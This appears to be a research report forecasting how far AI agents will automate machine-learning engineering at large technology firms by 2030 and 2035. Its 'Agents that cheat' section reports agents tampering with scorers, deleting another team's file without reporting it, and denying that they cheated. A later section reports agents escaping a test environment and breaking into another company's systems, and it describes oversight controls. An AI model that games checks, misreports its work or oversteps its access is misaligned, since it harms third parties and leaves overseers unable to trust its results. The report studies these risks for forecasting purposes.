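Human review no longer caps output if people stop reviewing every change. The software company StrongDM has gone furthest, instructing its agents that people must not review the code. In a less extreme case, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and found that they had roughly doubled their merged pull requests by April 2026. After allowing for company-wide trends, the paper attributes only about a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed by AI rose to 84 percent.

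The share of changes that engineers later had to undo stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after merging. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, bug reports per developer didn't rise either, although the typical firm in that study seems to have reviewed changes more carefully. These measures are crude, because a ranking model that loses revenue may produce no bug report.

Meta uses a system called RADAR to decide which code changes can skip human review. RADAR estimates each change's risk of causing an incident, has a language model read the code, runs automatic checks, and merges the change if it passes everything. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The merged changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, mostly because RADAR accepts changes that were already less likely to cause them. In one example from Adams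 and colleagues, the risk score flags a tenth of all changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents, so a flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one before anybody has reviewed either. RADAR's low incident rate therefore doesn't prove that human review is unnecessary, but it does show that a large firm can safely stop reading many routine changes.

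The evidence on whether AI can take over the harder reviews is less encouraging. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with reviews than those who didn't, though developers with the worst backlogs may be the most likely to try it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that programmers adopted human reviewers' suggestions more often than AI agents'. Some of these agents are now several models out of date. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* cites researchers who expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks.

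Some of the work around code review may be easier to automate than the judgment it requires. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a Google figure that steering an average change from submission to approval takes about 60 minutes of active attention. At that rate, an engineer whose agents produced 40 changes a week would spend a full 40-hour week steering them. Agents can answer many of the review comments and rerun the tests, and Newman and colleagues recommend that engineers get an AI review before asking a person for one.

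Chen and Stratton's simulation gives a rough idea of the delay. If review stays at its current pace, software output is 57.8 percent higher by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output is 341.4 percent higher. Assuming steady growth, the faster path passes 57.8 percent after about a year and a half, so slow review delays reaching that level by about three and a half years, and higher levels by more. Large technology firms will probably face a shorter delay on routine work, given how quickly He and colleagues' company and Meta automated part of their review. For changes that could lose a lot of money, the delay could still last years.

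A bad outage could lead firms to have people review more code again. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that the company began requiring a senior engineer's approval for all AI code after AI-generated changes caused outages. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report in which four in five organizations had experienced outages because of AI code. That figure is weak evidence of how often such code fails, because a company with one brief outage counts as much as a company with fifty.

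Not every outage at a company that uses AI has much to do with AI. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) describes bank outages in November 2026 that followed hurried security patches. AI had found the flaws faster than people could test the repairs, even though Bank of America had put 1,000 contractors and 3,000 of its own staff on the work. But Roda's *When nobody checks the work* reports that nobody has linked AI to the failures at Microsoft and the US aviation regulator the same month. Both began with a routine change that existing safeguards failed to catch.

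Many firms have also handed code review to AI agents without setting clear standards for it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In the survey, 47 percent said their organizations relied on agents to review code those agents had written, and only 14 percent had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI code. CodeRabbit, which paid for the survey, sells AI review and benefits if review looks like a problem. Having agents review their own code is still risky, because an agent that misunderstood the request will probably misunderstand it again when it checks the result.

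### Agents that cheat

An agent can also produce a false result. In reward hacking, the agent raises its score or appears to finish the job without doing what the user wanted. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each model attempts every variant five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

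InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent. The rate was 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7, 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 8.0 percent for Google's newer and larger Gemini 4 Neon. A firm that uses only its own models may therefore have a much bigger problem with cheating than a firm that can buy whichever model cheats least.

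Work on ranking models is unusually vulnerable to cheating, because engineers use a score to guide the work and keep only the best results. An agent can raise accuracy by letting test data leak into the training data, dropping difficult examples or editing the evaluation script. Suppose agents run 1,000 experiments, of which 20 produce a real improvement, and every run in which an agent cheats also looks like an improvement. At a cheating rate of 0.8 percent, there are eight false improvements and 20 real ones, so 29 percent of the apparent improvements are false. At 4.1 percent, false improvements outnumber real ones by about two to one. At 62.8 percent, about 97 percent of the apparent improvements are false.

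Real figures should be lower, since not every kind of cheating raises the score and Gray Swan's scenarios may encourage cheating more than a typical training run does. To catch cheating that does raise the score, the firm needs to recheck only the apparent successes, 61 in the example's middle case, using fresh data and evaluation code that the agent cannot edit. Large firms already run live trials before a launch, which would expose most false gains in accuracy but would be less likely to expose an agent that had used data it wasn't allowed to use.

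Asking an agent whether it cheated is no substitute for such checks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it. A firm that trains agents on its own experiment scores could make the problem worse. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research published in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

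Better training has brought the cheating rate close to zero on Gray Swan's test for at least one model. At firms that can use such models, cheating is therefore more likely to delay automation by months than by years, while they build evaluations that agents can't access. Firms would need those evaluations even if cheating were rare, because an agent that cheats in 0.8 percent of runs does so about 80 times in 10,000.

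### Token bills and chips

AI providers charge by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word. In the spring of 2026, some technology companies encouraged engineers to use as many tokens as they liked and ranked them on leaderboards. This practice, known as "tokenmaxxing", emerged in early May, but companies soon began to back away from it. In late May, Uber's chief operating officer conceded that the rising cost was becoming unacceptable, and Amazon scrapped its leaderboard, according to The News International's *AI is reshaping software engineering, here's what developers say* (2026), which summarizes a Business Insider investigation. In June, the companies turned to containing costs.

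At He and colleagues' company, which set no token limits, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer grew only by a factor of about 1.7 over the same months, so Claude Code spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

An agent bill of $856 a month is small next to a machine-learning engineer's pay. An engineer who costs a firm $500,000 a year costs about $250 an hour, so the agent pays for itself if it saves three and a half hours a month. Another twentyfold rise would bring the bill to about $17,000 a month, or 41 percent of the engineer's cost, and the agent would have to save 68 hours. Many agents might still save that much time, but the firm would no longer give every engineer unlimited access to agents.

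Leaderboards rewarded engineers for using tokens whether or not the work was useful, so the companies' cuts to token spending look more like an effort to reduce waste than a limit on automation. Better models can raise or lower costs, since they need fewer attempts at each task but encourage engineers to give them longer ones. Budgets might delay the least valuable uses for some months, but they are unlikely to make a firm do routine work by hand if an agent does it for a tenth of the price.

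Chips are a harder constraint to remove. Google and Meta can run agents on their own processors and avoid paying a retail price, but they also need those processors to serve customers, train new AI models and run the experiments the agents propose. If a team has 6,400 processors and each training run needs 64 of them for three days, it can complete about 1,000 runs a month, whether engineers and agents propose 1,000 or 50,000. The team can learn more only by getting more chips or choosing its experiments better. Models are getting better at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 5.5 matched the best experts' scores with less than half the processor time. Building data centres takes years, so a chip shortage could hold down the number of experiments for much of the period, but it would not stop agents from doing a larger share of the experiments that run.

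### What agents may touch

Agents can do routine work only if they have access to the data, the processors and, for some tasks, the live system, and each kind of access carries a risk. InternetUA reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. An agent that behaved the same way with access to an advertising platform's live database could do considerable damage.

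In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model as they would any powerful insider who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's control. He said an authorized person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026). Large firms already limit what a single employee can do, for example by requiring a second person's approval, so most of the necessary controls exist. But these controls work only as fast as people can respond. If an agent needs permission 20 times in an afternoon, someone has to be available to give it each time.

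Meta's rules for RADAR show how a firm can grant access step by step. One of Meta's agents works from runbooks, which are preset instructions for a particular kind of code change, and each runbook has its own daily limit of 10 to 2,000 changes. A runbook qualifies only if its changes have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and have rarely needed undoing. Approved changes wait before they merge so that a person can still reject them. Some code stays off limits, including code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on companies' financial controls. At an advertising business, that probably includes parts of the billing system. A good record raises the limits, so the rules slow automation less as models improve, but only after the firm has watched the better models for long enough.

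AI developers themselves have added delays before a model reaches engineers. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, the company describes the rules it has adopted since. Frontier training runs without a live internet connection, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, and a model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

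METR's time horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months, and an 11-day pause is about a tenth of that, so it hardly matters to a forecast for 2030. The reviews could matter slightly more. If each one delayed a new model by three months, engineers would stay three months behind the research frontier without falling further behind each year. A serious incident could have a larger effect, because a firm might withdraw permissions from all its agents at once and restore them one by one.

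### Old code and unwritten knowledge

Agents help much less with old code than with new code, if the company He and colleagues studied is typical. Adopting AI raised developers' pull requests by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 and by about 12 percent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The company wrote its old core in Ruby, starting in 2012, and its newer services mostly in other languages, so language may explain part of the difference. Still, the difference is large, and most of the systems that earn money at the biggest technology firms were built before 2022.

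*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes maintenance problems particular to machine-learning systems. It treats them as technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. Sculley and colleagues suggest that a mature system may consist of at most 5 percent machine-learning code and at least 95 percent "glue code", which moves data in and out of general-purpose packages. They also describe a principle they call "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns from all its inputs together, so removing one input, or changing how another program calculates it, can shift the weight the model gives to all the others.

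Some of these connections are undocumented. A team may use another team's model predictions without telling it, so an improvement to an ad-ranking model can disrupt a spending forecast elsewhere in the company. Code left over from old experiments can also start running again. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently for this reason. An agent can trace every link in code it can search, but it can't learn from the code that a strange rule dates from a promise to an advertiser, or that the engineer who left in 2023 never trusted a certain data feed.

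Agents are also good at some kinds of code cleanup. The Meta agent that works from runbooks removes dead code, simplifies tangled functions and moves programs to newer frameworks. When Adams and colleagues wrote, it was merging about 3,000 changes a week, and 59 percent of them needed no human revision. Newman and colleagues found that developers valued employers' efforts to write down unwritten knowledge for AI tools to use. Cleaner code and better documentation both make later tasks easier to automate, whichever model does them.

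The delay is likely to be years for the oldest and most valuable systems. Firms are reluctant to rebuild a program that brings in millions of dollars a day just to make it easier for agents to work on, and interviewing the few people who understand it takes time from the busiest engineers. For newer systems, and for old ones with good tests, the delay may be only months.

### Law and deliberate slowdown

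Almost no laws limit how much engineering work a firm may give to AI. The new American AI laws apply to the companies that develop the most capable models. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). An Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). These laws might delay a model's release, but they do not restrict how an advertising company's engineers use it afterwards.

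Employment law mostly affects how firms cut jobs. US federal law requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and New York asks them whether AI was a cause, but neither requirement prevents the layoff. European employers must consult workers' representatives before collective redundancies. In Germany, works councils also have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which may include an agent that logs everything an engineer asks of it. These rules can delay job cuts by months and make them more expensive, but employers can avoid most of the rules by not replacing people who leave.

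Rules about products may slow task automation more than rules about AI or jobs do. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks of their recommendation and advertising systems every year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. An agent can draft the assessment, but the company is still responsible for it and will want a person to read it. The requirement therefore keeps some work for people, but it does not prevent an agent from building the system.

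A government could go further and halt the training of more powerful models. If no developer released a stronger model for a year, the dates projected from METR's time horizon would all be a year later. Firms could still install the models they had and learn to use them, which seems to matter a great deal. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose as they gained experience with AI, and the researchers found no extra gain for AI users after any of three major model releases. Their estimates are imprecise because few developers were still working without AI by then, which left a small comparison group. If large firms were still catching up with the models already on sale, a one-year halt would probably delay automation there by less than a year.

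### Why large technology firms may be less constrained

One counterargument is that these obstacles mostly affect other organizations. A hospital or a bank has to buy its AI tools, fit them to software it didn't write and persuade a regulator. Meta could build RADAR because it had years of records showing which changes caused incidents, released changes in stages and could quickly undo bad ones. Large technology firms also have engineers who can write evaluations, their own processors and enough repetitive work to justify building the tools. A tool that saves ten minutes per change is worth building at a firm that makes a million changes, but would waste money at one that makes a thousand.

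This argument is convincing for review of low-risk code, cheating and token costs, but weaker for old systems. The largest firms have huge codebases full of internal tools that are absent from models' training data, and a mistake that reaches billions of users does far more damage than one at a small company. These firms also attract more attention from regulators and attackers. He and colleagues describe their mid-sized company as an unusually favourable site for AI, because it set no limits on AI tools and encouraged engineers to experiment. Even so, the company needed ten months to double its number of pull requests.

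The delays also overlap. Suppose a firm needs two years to automate most of its review and three years to prepare its old systems for agents. If it does both at once, the delay is three years rather than five. The delay approaches five years only if one task has to wait for the other. For example, the firm may be unable to write reliable automatic checks for an old system until someone has worked out what the system is supposed to do.

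## Published forecasts and how to build one for 2030 and 2035

Few published forecasts explicitly account for the delays that large firms face. Some predict what AI will be able to do, whether or not anyone uses it, and others predict employment directly. None of those below is specifically about machine-learning engineers at large technology firms, so a forecast for them has to be built from component estimates.

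### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

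Lifland and colleagues used several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027. Extending workers' own reports of their uplift gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks gives late 2027. A more complex model, limited to the runs that match METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, gives February 2027. The last two methods rely on data from one company. The forecasters also want an industry-wide pause, which gives them a reason to emphasize early dates, although a forecast for 2027 will soon be easy to check.

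Company leaders have made bolder claims with less explanation. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year able to work effectively as a mid-level engineer. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. Neither man gave a numerical probability. Both lead companies that benefit when investors expect AI to be powerful, though a warning about unemployment can also attract regulation.

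Anthropic's staff are also optimistic about AI's abilities. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic survey, found that over half of them expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. The staff have seen the best models up close, but people who doubt that AI will progress quickly are less likely to work there. Anthropic has also published three economic scenarios. In one, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly on its own, according to *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026). In another, AI has about as much economic impact as the internet.

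Forecasting panels expect slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every desk job, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts gave even odds that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time. Superforecasters expected this by 2028.

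Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public which of three scenarios would best describe AI at the end of 2030. Each scenario includes a standard for freelance software jobs:

- slow progress, in which AI can handle half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day;
- moderate progress, in which it can handle almost all jobs that take five days;
- rapid progress, in which it surpasses all freelance software engineers.

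Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 38.6, 47.4 and 14.0 percent. Superforecasters thought slow progress was more likely, giving it 45.0 percent and rapid progress 12.6 percent. The survey closed in February 2026. On METR's tasks, which are less messy than most freelance jobs, public models had passed the slow scenario's software standard by November. Karger and colleagues also required AI to be as cheap and reliable as people, so the scenario may not have been fully met.

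Extending a trend line gives a higher figure. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030. But success here means "minimally sufficient quality", and an ad-ranking model that was only minimally sufficient would make less money than the one it replaced.

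### Forecasts of employment

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects employment in computer and mathematical occupations to grow 7.3 percent from 2025 to 2035, about twice as fast as employment overall. It projects growth of 34.6 percent for data scientists, 21.8 percent for computer and information research scientists, and 10.2 percent, or about 174,700 jobs, for software developers. The software developer figures come from Wagedex's *Software Developers*, which republishes the official data. The official classification has no separate entry for machine-learning engineers, so their projected growth could be anywhere from about 10 to 35 percent, depending on which of these three occupations they are counted under.

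The bureau now projects about a third fewer new developer jobs than in its previous edition. That edition projected growth of 15.8 percent, or 267,700 jobs, from 2024 to 2034, according to a July summary by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). The bureau raised its growth projection for data scientists slightly, from 33.5 percent.

BLS has no product to sell, but its projections assume full employment and technological progress in line with history, so they exclude the main possibility at issue, that technology advances much faster. BLS warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" in that case, and it describes the projections as what would happen under its assumptions, not as a forecast. In August 2026 it began ranking occupations by exposure to AI, but the rankings do not predict job losses. TechInformed points out that web developers are in the most exposed category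 and that BLS still projects their employment to grow by nearly 4 percent.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect US employment of software developers to decline modestly. On 5 December 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* were for employment to be 6.7 percent below its 2025 level in 2030 and 10.4 percent below it in 2035. The middle half of the combined forecast runs from a fall of 21.9 percent to a rise of 5.3 percent for 2030, and from a fall of 31.8 percent to a rise of 4.9 percent for 2035. Only 45 people forecast the 2030 figure and 61 the 2035 figure, though they have little to gain from a particular answer. The same group expects developers' median hourly wage to rise 9.7 percent by 2035.

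Employers predict even smaller changes. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, who expected AI to cut employment at their own firms by an average of 0.7 percent over three years. These executives will make many of the hiring decisions, but most of their firms have no engineering staff comparable to Meta's. The World Economic Forum's survey of more than 1,000 employers lists AI and machine-learning specialists among the fastest-growing jobs to 2030, according to FM magazine's *The future of jobs*.

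Narayanan and Kapoor expect total demand for software engineers to stay healthy, though they warn that individual engineers may still have unstable careers. They reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once its abilities pass some threshold. They argue from evidence about software firms but give no date or probability, so their prediction is hard to score. They also have a position to defend, since they publish under the title *AI as Normal Technology*.

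| Forecaster | Event | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather keep AI than the best human researchers | 2027 | Likely |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Amodei | Unemployment reaches 10–20% | About 2030 | Possible |
| Anthropic staff | AI can do at least 80% of their own current work | 2030 | Over half expect it |
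| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Moderate or rapid AI progress | End of 2030 | 61% |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 50% |
| The same experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 | Median date, if it happens before 2100 |
| BLS | Change in US software developer jobs from 2025 | 2035 | +10.2% |
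| Metaculus | Change in US software developer jobs from 2025 | 2030 and 2035 | −6.7% and −10.4% |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Demand for software engineers stays healthy | None | No probability |

### Different events and real disagreements

Many of these forecasts can come true together. Suppose Anthropic's staff are right and AI can do 80 percent of an engineer's work by 2030, and suppose firms use it for all of that work at 5 percent of the old cost. In the task model used earlier for headcount, employment is then

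0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8)^*e* = 0.2 / 0.24^*e*

of its old level, where *e* is the elasticity of demand for engineering. If *e* is 1.2, employment rises about 11 percent, close to the official projection for 2035. If *e* is 1.08, it falls about 7 percent, as Metaculus forecasters expect by 2030. It halves if *e* is 0.64. All three results follow from the same forecast of what AI can do.

Similarly, Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mostly about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less about how soon it would arrive. Economists expected the US economy to grow only 2.5 percent a year, even though they thought moderate or rapid AI progress was more likely than not. The reason they gave most often was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and personal computers did.

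Sacher and colleagues found that, among both Anthropic staff and US workers, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment. The link is about equally strong in the two groups, so the staff and the public seem to differ mainly about what AI will be able to do. This contrasts with the earlier finding but doesn't contradict it, because the earlier finding compares experts with one another, while Sacher and colleagues compare an AI company's staff with the general population.

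The wording of a question can also create disagreement. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would outperform people at all tasks was 2047. For the automation of all occupations, it was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects as a known weakness of expert surveys, along with the possibility that optimists are more likely to take part.

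The gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is harder to explain, because both describe AI that can do nearly all desk work. The panel's forecast implies about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, assuming an 80 percent chance that it arrives before 2100 and a 25 percent chance that it arrives by 2039 if it arrives at all. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI meets a more demanding standard before 2028. The panel answered six months earlier, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and had to predict when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be after it is built. These differences might explain a gap of a few years, but not one of more than a decade.

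### How past forecasts have done

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a 60 percent chance of a horizon between about 15 and 40 hours. In March, Cotra called that forecast too low and guessed more than 100 hours. The January forecast has held up better so far, since METR's November figure is 27 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, public models would need almost seven more months to reach 100 hours. METR had switched to harder tasks by November, so the comparison is inexact.

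Most other forecasts of AI capability have been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. In 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 94 percent in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23 percent by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53 percent a year before then. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

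Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic and suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. The finding partly vindicates Todd's 2025 article, which argued that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility and which critics had called hype. But Todd also reports personal misses, including a revenue forecast that may prove too high.

Forecasts over short periods appear more accurate. For the end of 2025, the median forecaster in a survey predicted a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7 percent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median was 12.6 points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. The large misses were all too low, but they were far smaller than the errors on questions about later years. A forecast for 2030 has more in common with those longer-range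 forecasts.

Prominent predictions of job losses have mostly come too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. He has since admitted that his job predictions were wrong, according to an article on the conservative news site Townhall (Bolt, 2026). The 2020 prediction that the job title "machine-learning engineer" would vanish by 2030 also looks likely to fail.

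Some other missed forecasts were closer to correct than they sound. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025. At Anthropic the share had passed 80 percent by May 2026, so the prediction may have been only about a year early for that company. The ledger's 20 percent hit rate is a poor guide to forecasts in general, because the ledger tracks what it calls the loudest predictions and had settled only five. Zuckerberg's prediction is hard to settle because nobody specified which tests an AI "mid-level engineer" had to pass.

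AI capabilities have arrived sooner than forecast, but employment forecasts have a mixed record. Warnings of mass job loss were premature, while panels and economists expected little effect on employment by now. Todd, who shared their view, notes that they were right. Amodei's unemployment forecast still has several years to run. A forecaster could reasonably move published capability dates earlier, but should not move employment dates earlier by the same amount.

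Correctly predicting a calm 2026 is also weak evidence that a forecast for 2035 is right. In the task model, employment can grow until AI does about 90 percent of the work and then fall sharply. One professional forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expects roughly this pattern. In that forecast, extra demand from lower costs, along with tasks that still need a person, protects jobs until 2030, but AI's progress outweighs both by 2035.

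### A chain of three probabilities

A forecast for machine-learning engineers can keep these questions apart by multiplying three probabilities:

P(headcount halves) = P(able) × P(handed over, if able) × P(halves, if handed over).

The thresholds are the ones set at the start. "Able" means that by the end of 2030 agents can do more than half of routine work, "handed over" that large firms actually let them do it, and "halves" that headcount falls by at least half. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. With illustrative figures of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the chance that AI does most routine work is

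0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56,

and the chance that headcount also halves is

0.56 × 0.5 = 0.28.

A forecast needs a separate estimate of the chance that the job becomes supervision, because this could happen without a fall in headcount and before AI does half of the routine work.

The evidence supports a figure of about 0.8 for the first step. METR's trend reaches tasks that take a person a month before 2030 in nearly every version, and expert panels have underestimated progress on this measure. In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted that the longest time horizon at 80 percent success would be about three and a half hours at the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model with a horizon of three hours and six minutes. If the 80 percent horizon is now between 2.7 and 5.4 hours (a tenth to a fifth of 27 hours) and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach eight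 hours between January and May 2027. Experts gave that a 50 percent chance of happening by 2030. The remaining 0.2 allows for a slowdown and for agents having done much worse on production systems than on clean tests.

The 0.7 for handing work over depends on when agents can do that work. If they can do most routine work by the end of 2027, a firm has three years to build automatic checks and prepare its old systems. If they can't do it until 2030, few firms will have finished by December of that year. A forecaster who expects the later date should lower the 0.7 as well as the first figure.

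The chain also leaves out other possible causes, such as a deep recession, offshoring or cuts made in anticipation of AI, which could halve headcount even if agents never took over most routine work. If there is a 5 percent chance of this in the 44 percent of cases where the first two steps fail, it adds 0.44 × 0.05, or about 0.02, to the 0.28.

### Estimating the headcount step

A figure of 0.5 for the last step is hard to defend for 2030. One way to do better is to ask first whether firms would eventually want half as many engineers, and then whether they could get there in time. In the simplest headcount model, where *A* is the factor by which output per engineer rises, firms want half as many or fewer when

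*e* < 1 − ln 2 / ln *A*.

Meta's figure for early adopters, an *A* of 5.3, gives a limit of 0.58. Nobody knows the elasticity for large firms. If a forecaster considers every value from 0 to 1.5 equally likely, the chance that the elasticity is below the limit is 0.58/1.5, or 0.39. With an *A* of 2.8, the chance would be 0.22.

Headcount also takes time to fall. If a firm stopped hiring and 10 percent of its engineers left each year, headcount would not halve until 2033, so halving it by the end of 2030 would almost certainly take large layoffs. A forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* points out that employment of photographic process workers took five years to fall by half, from 2010 to 2015, even though digital cameras had already made their work effectively obsolete. Suppose, then, that a firm that wants half as many engineers has a 30 percent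 chance of getting there by the end of 2030 and a 90 percent chance by the end of 2035. The last step becomes 0.39 × 0.3, or 0.12, for 2030 and 0.39 × 0.9, or 0.35, for 2035.

The first two figures in the table also rise, to 0.95 and 0.9 for 2035, because most of the obstacles at large firms should delay automation by a few years at most.

| Date | Able | Handed over | Halves | AI does most routine work | Headcount also halves |
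|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, first illustration | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 2030, allowing for time to adjust | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 2035, first illustration | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 2035, allowing for time to adjust | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.30 |

The Metaculus forecasts provide a rough check on the chain's estimates. If the lower half of each forecast has the shape of a normal curve, the chance that US developer employment halves is about 3 percent by 2030 and 11 percent by 2035, compared with the chain's 7 and 30 percent. Some difference makes sense, because a few large firms can shrink without lowering national employment if their former engineers find work elsewhere. But a forecaster who trusts the Metaculus group and expects large firms to follow national employment would reduce the last step for 2035 from 0.35 to about 0.12.

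### Which step matters most

When figures are multiplied together, changing any one of them by 10 percent changes the answer by 10 percent. The figures with the widest plausible ranges, in percentage terms, can therefore change the answer most. The next table starts from the first two illustrations and changes one step at a time, across ranges that are also illustrative.

| Step changed | Range for 2030 | Chance that headcount halves by 2030 | Range for 2035 | Chance that headcount halves by 2035 |
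|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 0.6–0.95 | 0.21–0.33 | 0.85–0.99 | 0.38–0.45 |
| Handed over | 0.5–0.9 | 0.20–0.36 | 0.75–0.97 | 0.36–0.46 |
| Halves | 0.05–0.7 | 0.03–0.39 | 0.1–0.8 | 0.09–0.68 |

The last step affects the headcount forecast far more than the other two. By 2035 the first two are close to 1, and almost all the uncertainty is about what firms do with engineers whose routine work AI has taken over. A forecast of task automation alone is less sensitive, and for 2030 it depends slightly more on whether firms hand work over to agents than on whether agents can do it.

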